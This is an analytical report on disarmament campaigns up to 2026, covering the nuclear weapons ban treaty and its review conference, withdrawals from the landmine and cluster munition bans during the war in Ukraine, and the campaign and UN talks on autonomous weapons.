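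The evidence alone does not settle which column is right, because choosing abolition also requires knowing how likely a large war would be without nuclear weapons and how likely a cheating state would be to rebuild them. The conferences spent little time on either question. But defenders of deterrence have no measurements of these likelihoods, and the campaign tried to put the burden of proof on them, as campaigners had done with landmines.

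The American strategists of the 1960s advised the government whose missiles they discussed, whereas the doctors and climate scientists mostly addressed the foreign ministries of states without nuclear weapons. The doctors and scientists helped those ministries explain why nuclear war was their business too, but told the nuclear powers little they did not already know. The specialists in this expert-activist coalition agreed on the goal before they assembled the evidence, and IPPNW had been campaigning for abolition long before Oslo.

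### From a pledge to a treaty

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred states eventually endorsed the pledge. In 2016 a UN working group recommended negotiations, and that December the General Assembly voted to hold them.

The United States had tried to prevent this. In October 2016 it sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against negotiations rather than abstain. The paper warned that a ban could damage defence cooperation even with allies that did not join it. Campaigners have quoted the paper since, because it suggests that Washington took the stigma seriously.

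The talks took four weeks, in March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017. *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Mukhatzhanova, 2017) describes a hurried process. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa wanted a short text that the conference could finish before opposition grew. Campaigners from about 100 organisations took part, and ICAN sent regional teams to brief delegations between meetings. On 3 July the chair, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, issued a draft, gave governments little more than a day to study it, and then accepted almost no changes. Adoption required a two-thirds majority, and the vote was 122 in favour, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

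The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the treaty negotiations, and it came because its parliament insisted after a citizens' petition. Norway had hosted the first conference and paid for some of the campaign, but its government changed in 2013 and it stayed away.

The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, station, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. States disagreed over the ban on threats. Sweden, Switzerland and Mexico said that the UN Charter already forbade threats of force, but other states wanted to outlaw deterrence itself, which is a standing threat to retaliate, and they won. Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing on their territory and clean up contaminated land. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, and the treaty came into force on 22 January 2021.

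Few members had to change anything to join the ban treaty. Most had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and many also belonged to regional treaties that ban the weapons in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia or the South Pacific. South Africa once built bombs and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet ones, but both had given them up by the end of the 1990s. The realist objection to the landmine treaty, that states ban weapons they can do without, therefore applies almost fully here.

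### Does the stigma work?

*The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) sets out the case that the treaty could discredit nuclear weapons. As evidence, supporters can point first to investors. In January 2018 ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in Europe, announced that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 306 financial institutions with stakes in or loans to such companies in 2022 and 260 in early 2025.

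It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to this. Norway's state oil fund, the best-known case, began excluding these companies in 2006, a year before ICAN's launch. European Union disclosure rules require large funds to report any exposure to landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, but not to nuclear weapons. The manufacturers did not run short of money, because their customers are governments that have been ordering more.

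The politics of countries that host American bombs or rely on American protection are also mixed:

- Belgium's parliament came fairly close in January 2020 to asking for the removal of American bombs from the country. The motion failed by 74 votes to 66.
- Germany attended the first meeting of the treaty's members as an observer in June 2022. Three months earlier it had chosen new American aircraft to carry the American bombs stored on its soil. By 2025 it had stopped sending observers.
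- Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign it, after an official inquiry advised against. It joined NATO in 2024.

*The Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Gibbons, 2017), published in the same month as the vote, reported that Germany had recently examined whether it could legally help pay for French and British nuclear weapons. The treaty gave opponents of hosting nuclear weapons a specific demand, but no host country has returned the bombs, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that demand much harder to make.

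Supporters cite one example of the treaty's influence outside the West. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, whatever the circumstances. That November the leaders of the G20, whose members include Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". ICAN believes the first statement prepared the way for the second, though Chinese and Indian worries about the war in Ukraine may explain the G20 statement equally well. World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* concedes that even Nina Tannenwald, a leading scholar of the taboo on nuclear use, has asked whether the taboo is "vanishing".

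The complaint that the campaign puts pressure only on democracies is largely right. Russia and China own their weapons industries, so foreign investors have few shares to sell, and neither government tolerates the protests and parliamentary motions that the strategy relies on. In 2023 Russia said it had moved nuclear weapons into Belarus, and the treaty did not prevent this. If only Western governments responded to the stigma against nuclear weapons, it would weaken only their side.

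The treaty's text is less one-sided than critics suggest. Cuba, Indonesia and others wanted it to ban the transit of nuclear weapons, but the chair left this out. According to Mukhatzhanova, a transit ban would mainly have affected American submarines. The weak Western response so far also counts against the critics, since the campaign has not disarmed the West or removed a single bomb from Belgium.

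### The quarrel over the non-proliferation treaty

Critics worried most that the ban would damage the NPT. They usually gave Iran as an example of a government that might leave the NPT to escape inspection, join the ban and claim that it still rejected nuclear weapons.

Basic IAEA inspections check that a country does not divert its declared nuclear material. After the agency discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, it wrote an additional protocol that helps inspectors look for undeclared material. Sweden, Switzerland and others wanted the new treaty to require both. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt refused, as they had for years in other forums, and many of the protocol's main advocates were absent. The negotiators adopted Ireland's proposal, which obliges each member to keep at least the inspections it already accepted when the treaty came into force.

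A country without the additional protocol can therefore join and never adopt it, while a country that gave up a nuclear arsenal would have to accept it or an equivalent. Mukhatzhanova doubted that today's nuclear powers would ever accept such unequal rules. The treaty also has few rules for verifying the destruction of an arsenal and leaves that to a future authority. Supporters could hardly have written those rules without the nuclear-armed countries, but that supports the critics' view that the treaty cannot by itself disarm anyone.

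The fear that countries would leave the NPT for the ban treaty has held up less well. Iran voted for the ban's text in 2017 but did not sign it. Leaving the ban takes a year's notice, compared with three months for the NPT, so the ban would be an odd choice for a country trying to avoid the NPT's restrictions. Before the negotiations, the British campaign group Article 36 argued in its *Statement on nuclear weapons and security to UN talks* that only opponents of a ban were claiming it would undermine the NPT, and that they had no evidence.

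The ban has probably added to the bad feeling between the two camps of NPT members, but it did not create the split. In 2026 the treaty's review ended without consensus for the third time running, as allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reports. The first of these failures, in 2015, came two years before the ban and concerned a proposed conference on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the text over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied. Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich, in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, treat the ban as a product of more than fifty years of argument over disarmament, which fits the order of events better than the view that the ban caused the split.

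### Two survey experiments

ICAN's strategy depends on public opinion, and three political scientists tested how firm that opinion is. In Japan, which relies on American protection, Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people online. All of them read a paragraph explaining the treaty. One group then said whether Japan should join, while four others first read an argument against it:

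- security: joining might undermine American nuclear protection;
- institutions: the treaty is weak and has no effective way to verify disarmament;
- norms: it might damage the NPT;
- social pressure: 74 percent of people who had answered like the respondent opposed it (an invented figure, as the researchers explained afterwards).

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a parallel experiment on 1,219 Americans. Daarstad, Park and Balogh re-ran the analysis for *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* (2023). They found no serious errors and reported the size of each effect.

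| Message read first | Change in American support | Support in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting level about 65% | 75% |
| Security | −17.0 points | 72–75% |
| Institutions | −19.1 points | 72–75% |
| Norms | −8.4 points | 72–75% |
| Social pressure | −10.4 points | 72–75% |

The American starting level is a rough average of the 72 percent for women and 58 percent for men in the replication. Criticism of the treaty as insecure or unenforceable would have turned this clear majority into a little under half. The warning about the NPT, which dominated the diplomatic dispute, had the smallest effect, and with a standard error of 4.4 points it is barely distinguishable from zero. Americans lost confidence in the treaty as a way to eliminate nuclear weapons, but none of the messages did much to change their general opposition to the weapons.

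In Japan no message made a significant difference. Each group had about 260 people, so the study could have missed a shift of several points, but probably not one as large as the shift among Americans. The 75 percent figure may be a little high, since the survey began on 9 August 2019, the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, and a poll by the broadcaster NHK put support at 66 percent. Both experiments also gave people only the case against the treaty, whereas in a real debate campaigners would answer it.

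Solid public support for the treaty has not changed Japanese policy. *Grappling with the TPNW*, a commentary from APLN, an Asia-Pacific network of security specialists, quotes a 2021 poll in which 71 percent of the public but only 28 percent of members of parliament favoured joining. Japan did not even send an observer to the members' meeting in March 2025, according to *Mixed Message* (2025). The campaign's founders had set out to build public support that would move governments to act, but in Japan that support predated the treaty, and the government has resisted it for nine years.

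### The first review, in 2026

By late 2026 the treaty had 75 members, and 26 more countries had signed but not ratified it. Together these countries are a majority of the world's states. The members have begun to give experts permanent roles, which Haas thought gave experts lasting influence. In 2022 they created a scientific advisory group to work on disarmament and the risks and effects of nuclear weapons. In 2024 the UN General Assembly commissioned an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, with only France, Russia and Britain voting against. The panel is due to report in 2027.

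The nuclear powers have meanwhile moved away from disarmament. They still have more than 12,000 warheads. The total has fallen since 2017, mainly because the United States and Russia have been dismantling warheads they had already retired. China's stock more than doubled, from an estimated 270 in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. ICAN estimated that the nine countries spent just over $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024, about 11 percent more than the year before. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reported a further rise.

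The treaty's members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, made the doctors' case for IPPNW (2026), as her colleagues had done in Oslo. The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever without using them "defies credibility". In their final declaration, the members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

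Members adopted that declaration and nine decisions by consensus, which is easier to reach when the nuclear powers are absent. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) describes the main practical result, an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing. Delegates put off creating the trust fund that would pay for it.

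## The landmine and cluster munition bans in wartime, 2022 to 2026

Both bans date from years when few European governments expected a large land war on their continent. In February 2022 Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where it has used both weapons extensively. Four years later, five of Russia's neighbours had left the mine ban and one of them had also left the cluster munitions ban, the first withdrawals from either treaty.

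### The countries that left

| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed the freedom to choose new weapons. Finland's government announced the same plan two weeks later. The ministers' statement gave no estimate of what mines would add to their defences, and Estonia's minister, Hanno Pevkur, said his country had no plans to make, stockpile or use them. But by December 2026, allies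 on NATO's eastern flank were planning to lay mines again, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

Lithuania had made a similar case for leaving the cluster munitions ban, arguing that giving up a weapon Russia was using freely weakened Lithuania's deterrence. The other four countries had never joined that treaty.

In the same period, Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the mine ban, which now has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Vanuatu joined the cluster munitions ban, bringing it back to 112 members. Lebanon's decision is the most interesting, because Israel and Hezbollah had fought a war on its territory in 2024.

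### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine, a party to the mine ban treaty since 2006, told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Landmine Monitor (2025) called the suspension unlawful and found growing signs that Ukraine had used mines in 2024 and 2025. Canada and the United Nations also say that the treaty does not allow suspension.

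The legal objections to Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban treaty are strong. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the treaty has no clause on suspension. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. General treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The drafters foresaw war, since they wrote a rule about withdrawing during one. Ukraine also cannot argue that Russia broke the treaty first, because Russia never joined it.

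Ukraine's complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss, because the treaty binds the country under attack but not the attacker. Defenders of the ban can answer that the laws of war protect civilians and apply whatever the enemy does. If members could suspend the ban when attacked, it would not apply when armies most wanted to use mines.

Under the withdrawal rule, a government that expects an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace, or it may be unable to leave. This gave Russia's other neighbours a reason to withdraw early.

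### American deliveries

In June 2022 the Biden administration brought back Obama's limits on American use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea. But in November and December 2024 it announced two deliveries of these mines to Ukraine. The deliveries appeared to reverse the export moratorium of 1992, one of the landmine campaign's first victories.

The United States also sent Ukraine cluster munitions at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. The Pentagon said it would send only shells with a failure rate of 2.35 percent or less. That is more than twice the limit Robert Gates set in 2008, and the M85's record in Lebanon suggests that test results can understate the number of duds in the field.

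Cluster Munition Monitor's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, which forbids members to transfer the weapon or help others do so. The concession in Article 21 covers joint military operations, so it would be hard to extend to a commercial delivery.

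The United States has also become more openly hostile to the convention. In December 2025 it voted against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, for the first time since the resolution was introduced in 2015. Russia cast the only other vote against, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not parties to the convention.

### What the casualty figures can show

The two campaigns' joint research network, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, counts people killed or injured each year. These are the totals as it first published them:

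| Year | Mines and other explosive remnants | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 | 360 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 149 |
| 2022 | 4,710 | 1,172 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 219 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |

The withdrawals can hardly have caused the rise in mine casualties in 2025, because the first took effect only on 27 December. The world total rose by 650, and Syria's rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602. Refugees were returning to Syria after the Assad government fell in late 2024, and many stepped on explosives left from a war that was mostly over. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had the most casualties of any country, at 1,891. Syria and Myanmar together account for half the world total, and neither has joined the treaty.

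The count also includes many casualties from weapons the treaty does not cover. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 and improvised mines 2,077. Anti-vehicle mines and unexploded bombs and shells account for much of the rest. The treaty also bans improvised mines that are set off by their victims, but armed groups make most of them. Casualties from factory-made mines, the closest of these figures to what the campaigners wanted to reduce, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to their highest level since 2011.

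Casualty totals depend on how many cases researchers can find. In June 2026 Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, and the final report five months later listed two and a half times as many. Comparisons with the 1990s are even less reliable. The campaign's researchers once estimated 15,000 to 20,000 new casualties a year, including unreported ones. Comparing that estimate with the 6,929 cases recorded in 2025 would make the treaty look more successful than the evidence supports.

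Recorded casualties mostly track wars. They fell below 3,500 in 2013 and had roughly doubled by 2015 as fighting spread in the Middle East, although the treaty had not changed. Measuring the treaty's effect would require knowing how many casualties there would have been without it. Comparing members with non-members doesn't provide that number, because governments that expected to need mines were less likely to join.

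*Landmines and Spatial Development* (2018), by the economists Giorgio Chiovelli, Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou, measured the effect of clearing mines more directly. Deminers reached different parts of Mozambique at different times, so the paper compared the dates of clearance with satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity. After clearance, activity grew strongly along transport routes and in trading centres, but only weakly in thinly populated countryside. This is good evidence that clearance helps, though Mozambique might have cleared some of that land without a treaty.

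In 2025, attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties and duds left behind caused only 117, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Ukraine had 927 of the total. Much of the argument before 2008 was about failure rates, but bomblets that never failed would still have caused most of these casualties. Duds cause harm for decades, however, and people in Laos are still dying from bombs dropped more than fifty years ago. Counts of attack victims are also too low. Nobody published casualty numbers for about 40 attacks in Ukraine in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Monitor* (2025).

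### Stockpiles, land and factories

The treaties' effect is clearest in the stockpiles their members have destroyed. Under the mine ban, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Under the cluster munitions ban, 42 countries have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and no member now reports any left to destroy. Armies throw away old ammunition, so some of this would have happened without the treaties, but probably not all of it and not by a legal deadline. Greece missed its mine ban deadline in 2008 and Ukraine missed its in 2010, and both still have mines.

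Clearance has gone more slowly than members promised. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Members had hoped to finish by 2025, but only five did so between 2014 and 2025, and Croatia followed in early 2026. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres, 95 percent of it in member states, and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Members release far more land through surveys than through digging. In 2024 they released about 1,115 square kilometres, 80 percent of it after researchers had studied records and questioned local people without searching the ground.

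The share in member states may be weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks, because more than half of the affected countries are members and clearance depends heavily on foreign money. The United States' freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted the clearance of cluster munitions in several regions. Later cancellations of American grants reduced the number of deminers in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan.

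Production has also shrunk. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Landmine Monitor listed 12 that still made them or had not ruled it out, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing them. It also found social media posts suggesting that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making them. The list for cluster munitions has 18 countries, none of them members of the ban, and there is evidence of recent production in nine, including Poland and Romania. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States.

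### Did the bans disarm the wrong countries?

Critics conclude from the war that the campaigners disarmed governments that keep their promises and left Russia, the most likely attacker, free to use the weapons. Finland is their best example. It joined the mine ban in 2012, destroyed about a million mines, and would now have to buy or make new ones. The critics also have a military argument, because Russian minefields, covered by artillery and drones, did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. A country with a long border and a small army could reasonably want the same kind of barrier.

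The reply comes from the Red Cross, which has argued since its 1996 study that anti-personnel mines have little military value. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare*, by two of its weapons specialists (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025), argues that the mines now have even less. With drones and sensors, an army can watch ground constantly, hit whatever crosses it, and move that firepower as the front shifts. Explosive line charges and remote-controlled machines clear paths through minefields faster than before. On the northern borders, marsh already slows an attacker, and electronic monitoring works even in snow above the 60th parallel.

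Tollefsen and Evans also cite analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war by Russia's defence ministry and by the Norwegian research institute that had tested the M85. Neither contained significant evidence that anti-personnel mines had produced a measurable advantage. But Tollefsen and Evans note that reports on the war rarely separate anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle ones. That limits their own argument as much as the critics', because an analysis that does not separate the two cannot show that anti-personnel mines achieved nothing. The two types are hard to assess separately because one traditional use of anti-personnel mines is to stop soldiers from clearing anti-vehicle mines by hand.

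Their cost comparison is weaker. They compare an American artillery shell that scatters mines, which costs about $13,500 in today's money, with a surveillance system that costs about $2,000. But the shell holds 36 mines, so each costs about $375, and a simple buried mine costs far less. They admit that the shell and the surveillance system are not directly comparable.

Their warning about careful armies is more persuasive. Supporters of mines can say that Finland or Poland would map and fence their minefields, as India and Pakistan largely did, but Australia also recorded its mines in Vietnam. Between 1967 and 1971, mines of the type Australia had laid in one 11-kilometre barrier killed 55 of its soldiers and wounded about 250, roughly a tenth of its casualties in the war. Self-destructing mines don't remove the danger, because some fail to self-destruct, and commanders then cannot tell which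 ground is safe.

Neither side has shown how much anti-personnel mines would add to a modern defence that already has anti-vehicle mines, drones and artillery. The critics' case is weakest for Ukraine, the one member that Russia has invaded. It kept a stock of mines in breach of the treaty and received more from the United States, so the ban did little to disarm it. For the five countries that left, the ban's main drawback so far is the expense of replacing the mines they destroyed, unless going without them made an attack more likely, which nobody can measure.

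The substitutes also cause harm. Tollefsen and Evans accept that the constant presence of drones spreads a fear similar to that caused by minefields, but over a wider area. Some drones now deliver anti-personnel mines.

### How the norm held up under threat

Security needs had predicted fairly well which countries joined the mine ban, and they also predicted which left. All five countries that left border Russia. Governments in Western Europe, which did not expect to fight on their own soil, stayed. Many of them had given up mines in the 1990s, when the danger seemed remote, so staying in the treaty has been a fairly easy test of the norm.

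The campaigners can point to Norway, the only NATO country with a land border with Russia that has kept to both bans. Norway had hosted the final negotiations on landmines and led those on cluster munitions, so leaving would have meant abandoning a policy on which it had built its reputation. Its border with Russia is also short and in the far north, which made the choice easier than it was for Finland.

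The 1997 negotiators worried mostly about powerful states that would stay outside the treaty. They refused to make an exception for Korea, which kept the ban absolute, so a member that later felt threatened had to either comply fully or leave. An exception for border minefields might have kept the five countries in the treaty, but it would also have let them lay the mines.

Members of the cluster munitions ban have complied better than members of the mine ban. Nobody has confirmed any use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by a country after it joined, whereas Ukraine has used mines while a member of the mine ban. But of the six NATO countries that border Russia, only Norway and Lithuania ever joined the cluster munitions ban, and Lithuania has left.

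## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, one of the founders of the landmine campaign, called for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a person's approval. It believed no army yet had them. The following April it joined other groups in London to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Many of the organisers had worked on earlier weapons bans. Mary Wareham, the coordinator, had campaigned against landmines, and Jody Williams spoke at the launch. Members included Mines Action Canada, Article 36 and Pugwash, whose conferences had brought American and Soviet physicists together during the Cold War.

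The campaign also had members who built or studied robots. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey had helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics, in 2009. Surgeons could describe what mines did to people, but Sharkey could only predict what a machine would get wrong, such as failing to notice that a soldier was surrendering. Campaigners also argued that nobody might be accountable for an unlawful killing by a machine, and that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill anyone.

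Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, disagreed. He argued that machines do not panic, take revenge or fire early to save themselves, so they might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He and Sharkey debated the question in front of diplomats in 2014. If engineers ever build such a machine, the prediction about errors will be wrong, but the moral objection will still apply because it does not depend on machines making mistakes. A government that accepts the moral objection would then have to accept more civilian deaths than if it used the machines.

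### Where to draw the line

In the same month as the Human Rights Watch report, the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The ICRC uses almost the same definition. By this definition, autonomous weapons had existed for decades. Since 1980, American warships had carried Phalanx guns, which can detect and shoot down an incoming missile on their own because a sailor would be too slow.

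The definition of an autonomous weapon determines what each government would have to give up under a ban. A ban on everything the Pentagon's definition covers would include missile defences that no navy would scrap. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, under which an unacceptable weapon would have no human control at any stage, be impossible to stop once started and learn by itself. China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up much, since hardly any army would want one.

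| Definition | Gun that shoots down missiles by itself | Drone that hunts for people of a given description | Software that proposes targets to an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2012 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Researchers' open letter, 2015 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| China, 2018 | Not covered | Only if nobody can stop it and it learns | Not covered |

Supporters of a ban disagreed about which weapons it should cover. The 2015 letter called for a ban on offensive weapons only, while the campaign opposed all fully autonomous ones. Offence is hard to distinguish from defence, because a gun that protects a ship can also protect an invading army. Article 36 proposed focusing on the person's role instead of the type of machine, and its phrase "meaningful human control" became the campaign's main demand. The phrase is hard to apply, though easy to support. For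 example, a human had formally approved every strike on people whom an Israeli system called Lavender marked as targets. But in 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that they had sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each person. The Israeli army disputed the account.

To get around the problem, the ICRC suggested in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot predict, and limit the targets, places and times for using the rest. The campaign adopted a similar position. With two sets of rules, fewer governments would fear a broad definition, because most of the weapons it covers would remain legal. Even so, 128 countries did not agree on a text defining the weapons until September 2026, in talks led by the Netherlands, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

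### Open letters and refusals

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter from AI researchers. They warned that if any major power went ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race was virtually inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap enough for terrorists and warlords to buy. They also feared that the weapons would turn the public against AI, and compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed by 2020, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020).

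In August 2017 Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, released a second letter, signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk. The signatories asked diplomats to find a way to protect everyone from the danger. They did not ask for a ban, although newspapers reported that they had. Governments had already agreed in 2013 to discuss the weapons, so neither letter put them on the diplomatic agenda, but the letters made it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

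AI researchers could also apply a kind of pressure that the doctors in the landmine campaign could not, because armies needed people like them to build the weapon. In early 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Walsh organised a boycott, and about fifty researchers promised not to work with any part of KAIST. Within days the university declared that it would not develop autonomous weapons and had never intended to, so the boycott may have achieved only a public promise.

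Pressure from its staff led Google to give up some military work in 2018. In March employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter of protest. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

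Maven was not an autonomous weapon, since analysts reviewed its results and officers chose the targets. The Google employees' protest did not stop the programme, because Palantir and other contractors continued it. In February 2025 Google removed the promise not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles. Employees who refuse work can change their employer's policy when their skills are scarce and the employer minds bad publicity, but a government can usually find another supplier.

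### Thirteen years in Geneva

The campaign had its first diplomatic success in November 2013, seven months after its launch, when the members of the CCW agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings for three years, then set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon.

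At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia and India were among those opposed, and because any member can block a decision, the existing talks continued instead. In 2023 members told the experts to draft elements of an agreement by the next review conference, in 2026, and left open whether it would be binding. Also in 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

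The experts finished their talks in September 2026. The day before they agreed, American and Russian opposition still made diplomats doubt there would be any result (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Campaigners thought the final report had been badly weakened.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a treaty. About a hundred countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for the advocacy group Lex International, described how the wording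 changed during the week:

| Time | What members would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

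The UN talks ended after four in the morning with an agreement to hold more talks. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

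The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the campaigners feared. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding one. But that committee had been told to write a convention, while the CCW's members have not agreed whether their text will be binding. Any one of them can also still block it in 2028.

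### Can experts prompt arms control for military AI?

In a 2019 article comparing military AI with nuclear weapons, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that organised epistemic communities, or networks of experts, can prompt arms control. American strategists had done so before the 1972 missile defence treaty by working out an argument for restraint that a government could adopt as policy. Maas doubted that the AI field was yet cohesive enough to do the same.

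The campaign's history supports his doubt. Thousands of researchers signed the letters, but this shows only that they shared a goal. Sharkey and Arkin disagreed about whether machines could follow the laws of war, a causal belief in Haas's terms, and others in the field took military contracts. The strategists of the 1960s disagreed about whether a particular missile defence would work, but they reasoned from the same theory. AI researchers have had no comparable theory of which autonomous weapons make war more likely.

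Maas also thought that assurances of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate. He drew on the idea of normal accidents, which holds that in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, some failures are unavoidable however careful the operators are. For example, an officer supervising a hundred drones may have no time to understand why they have all turned the wrong way. If Maas is right, governments could meet the campaign's main demand and still have serious accidents, so they would need to keep some systems out of war altogether.

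In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue that technical work is missing. They think AI researchers have concentrated on the long-term danger of superintelligent systems and neglected verification, the methods one country uses to check that another is keeping an agreement.

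The 1987 treaty that removed American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, which were different. Autonomy has no equivalent signature, because a drone that waits for its pilot's permission and one that does not can be the same aircraft running different software, and an update can turn one into the other. The cluster munitions treaty, by contrast, relied on features that anyone could check by taking the weapon apart.

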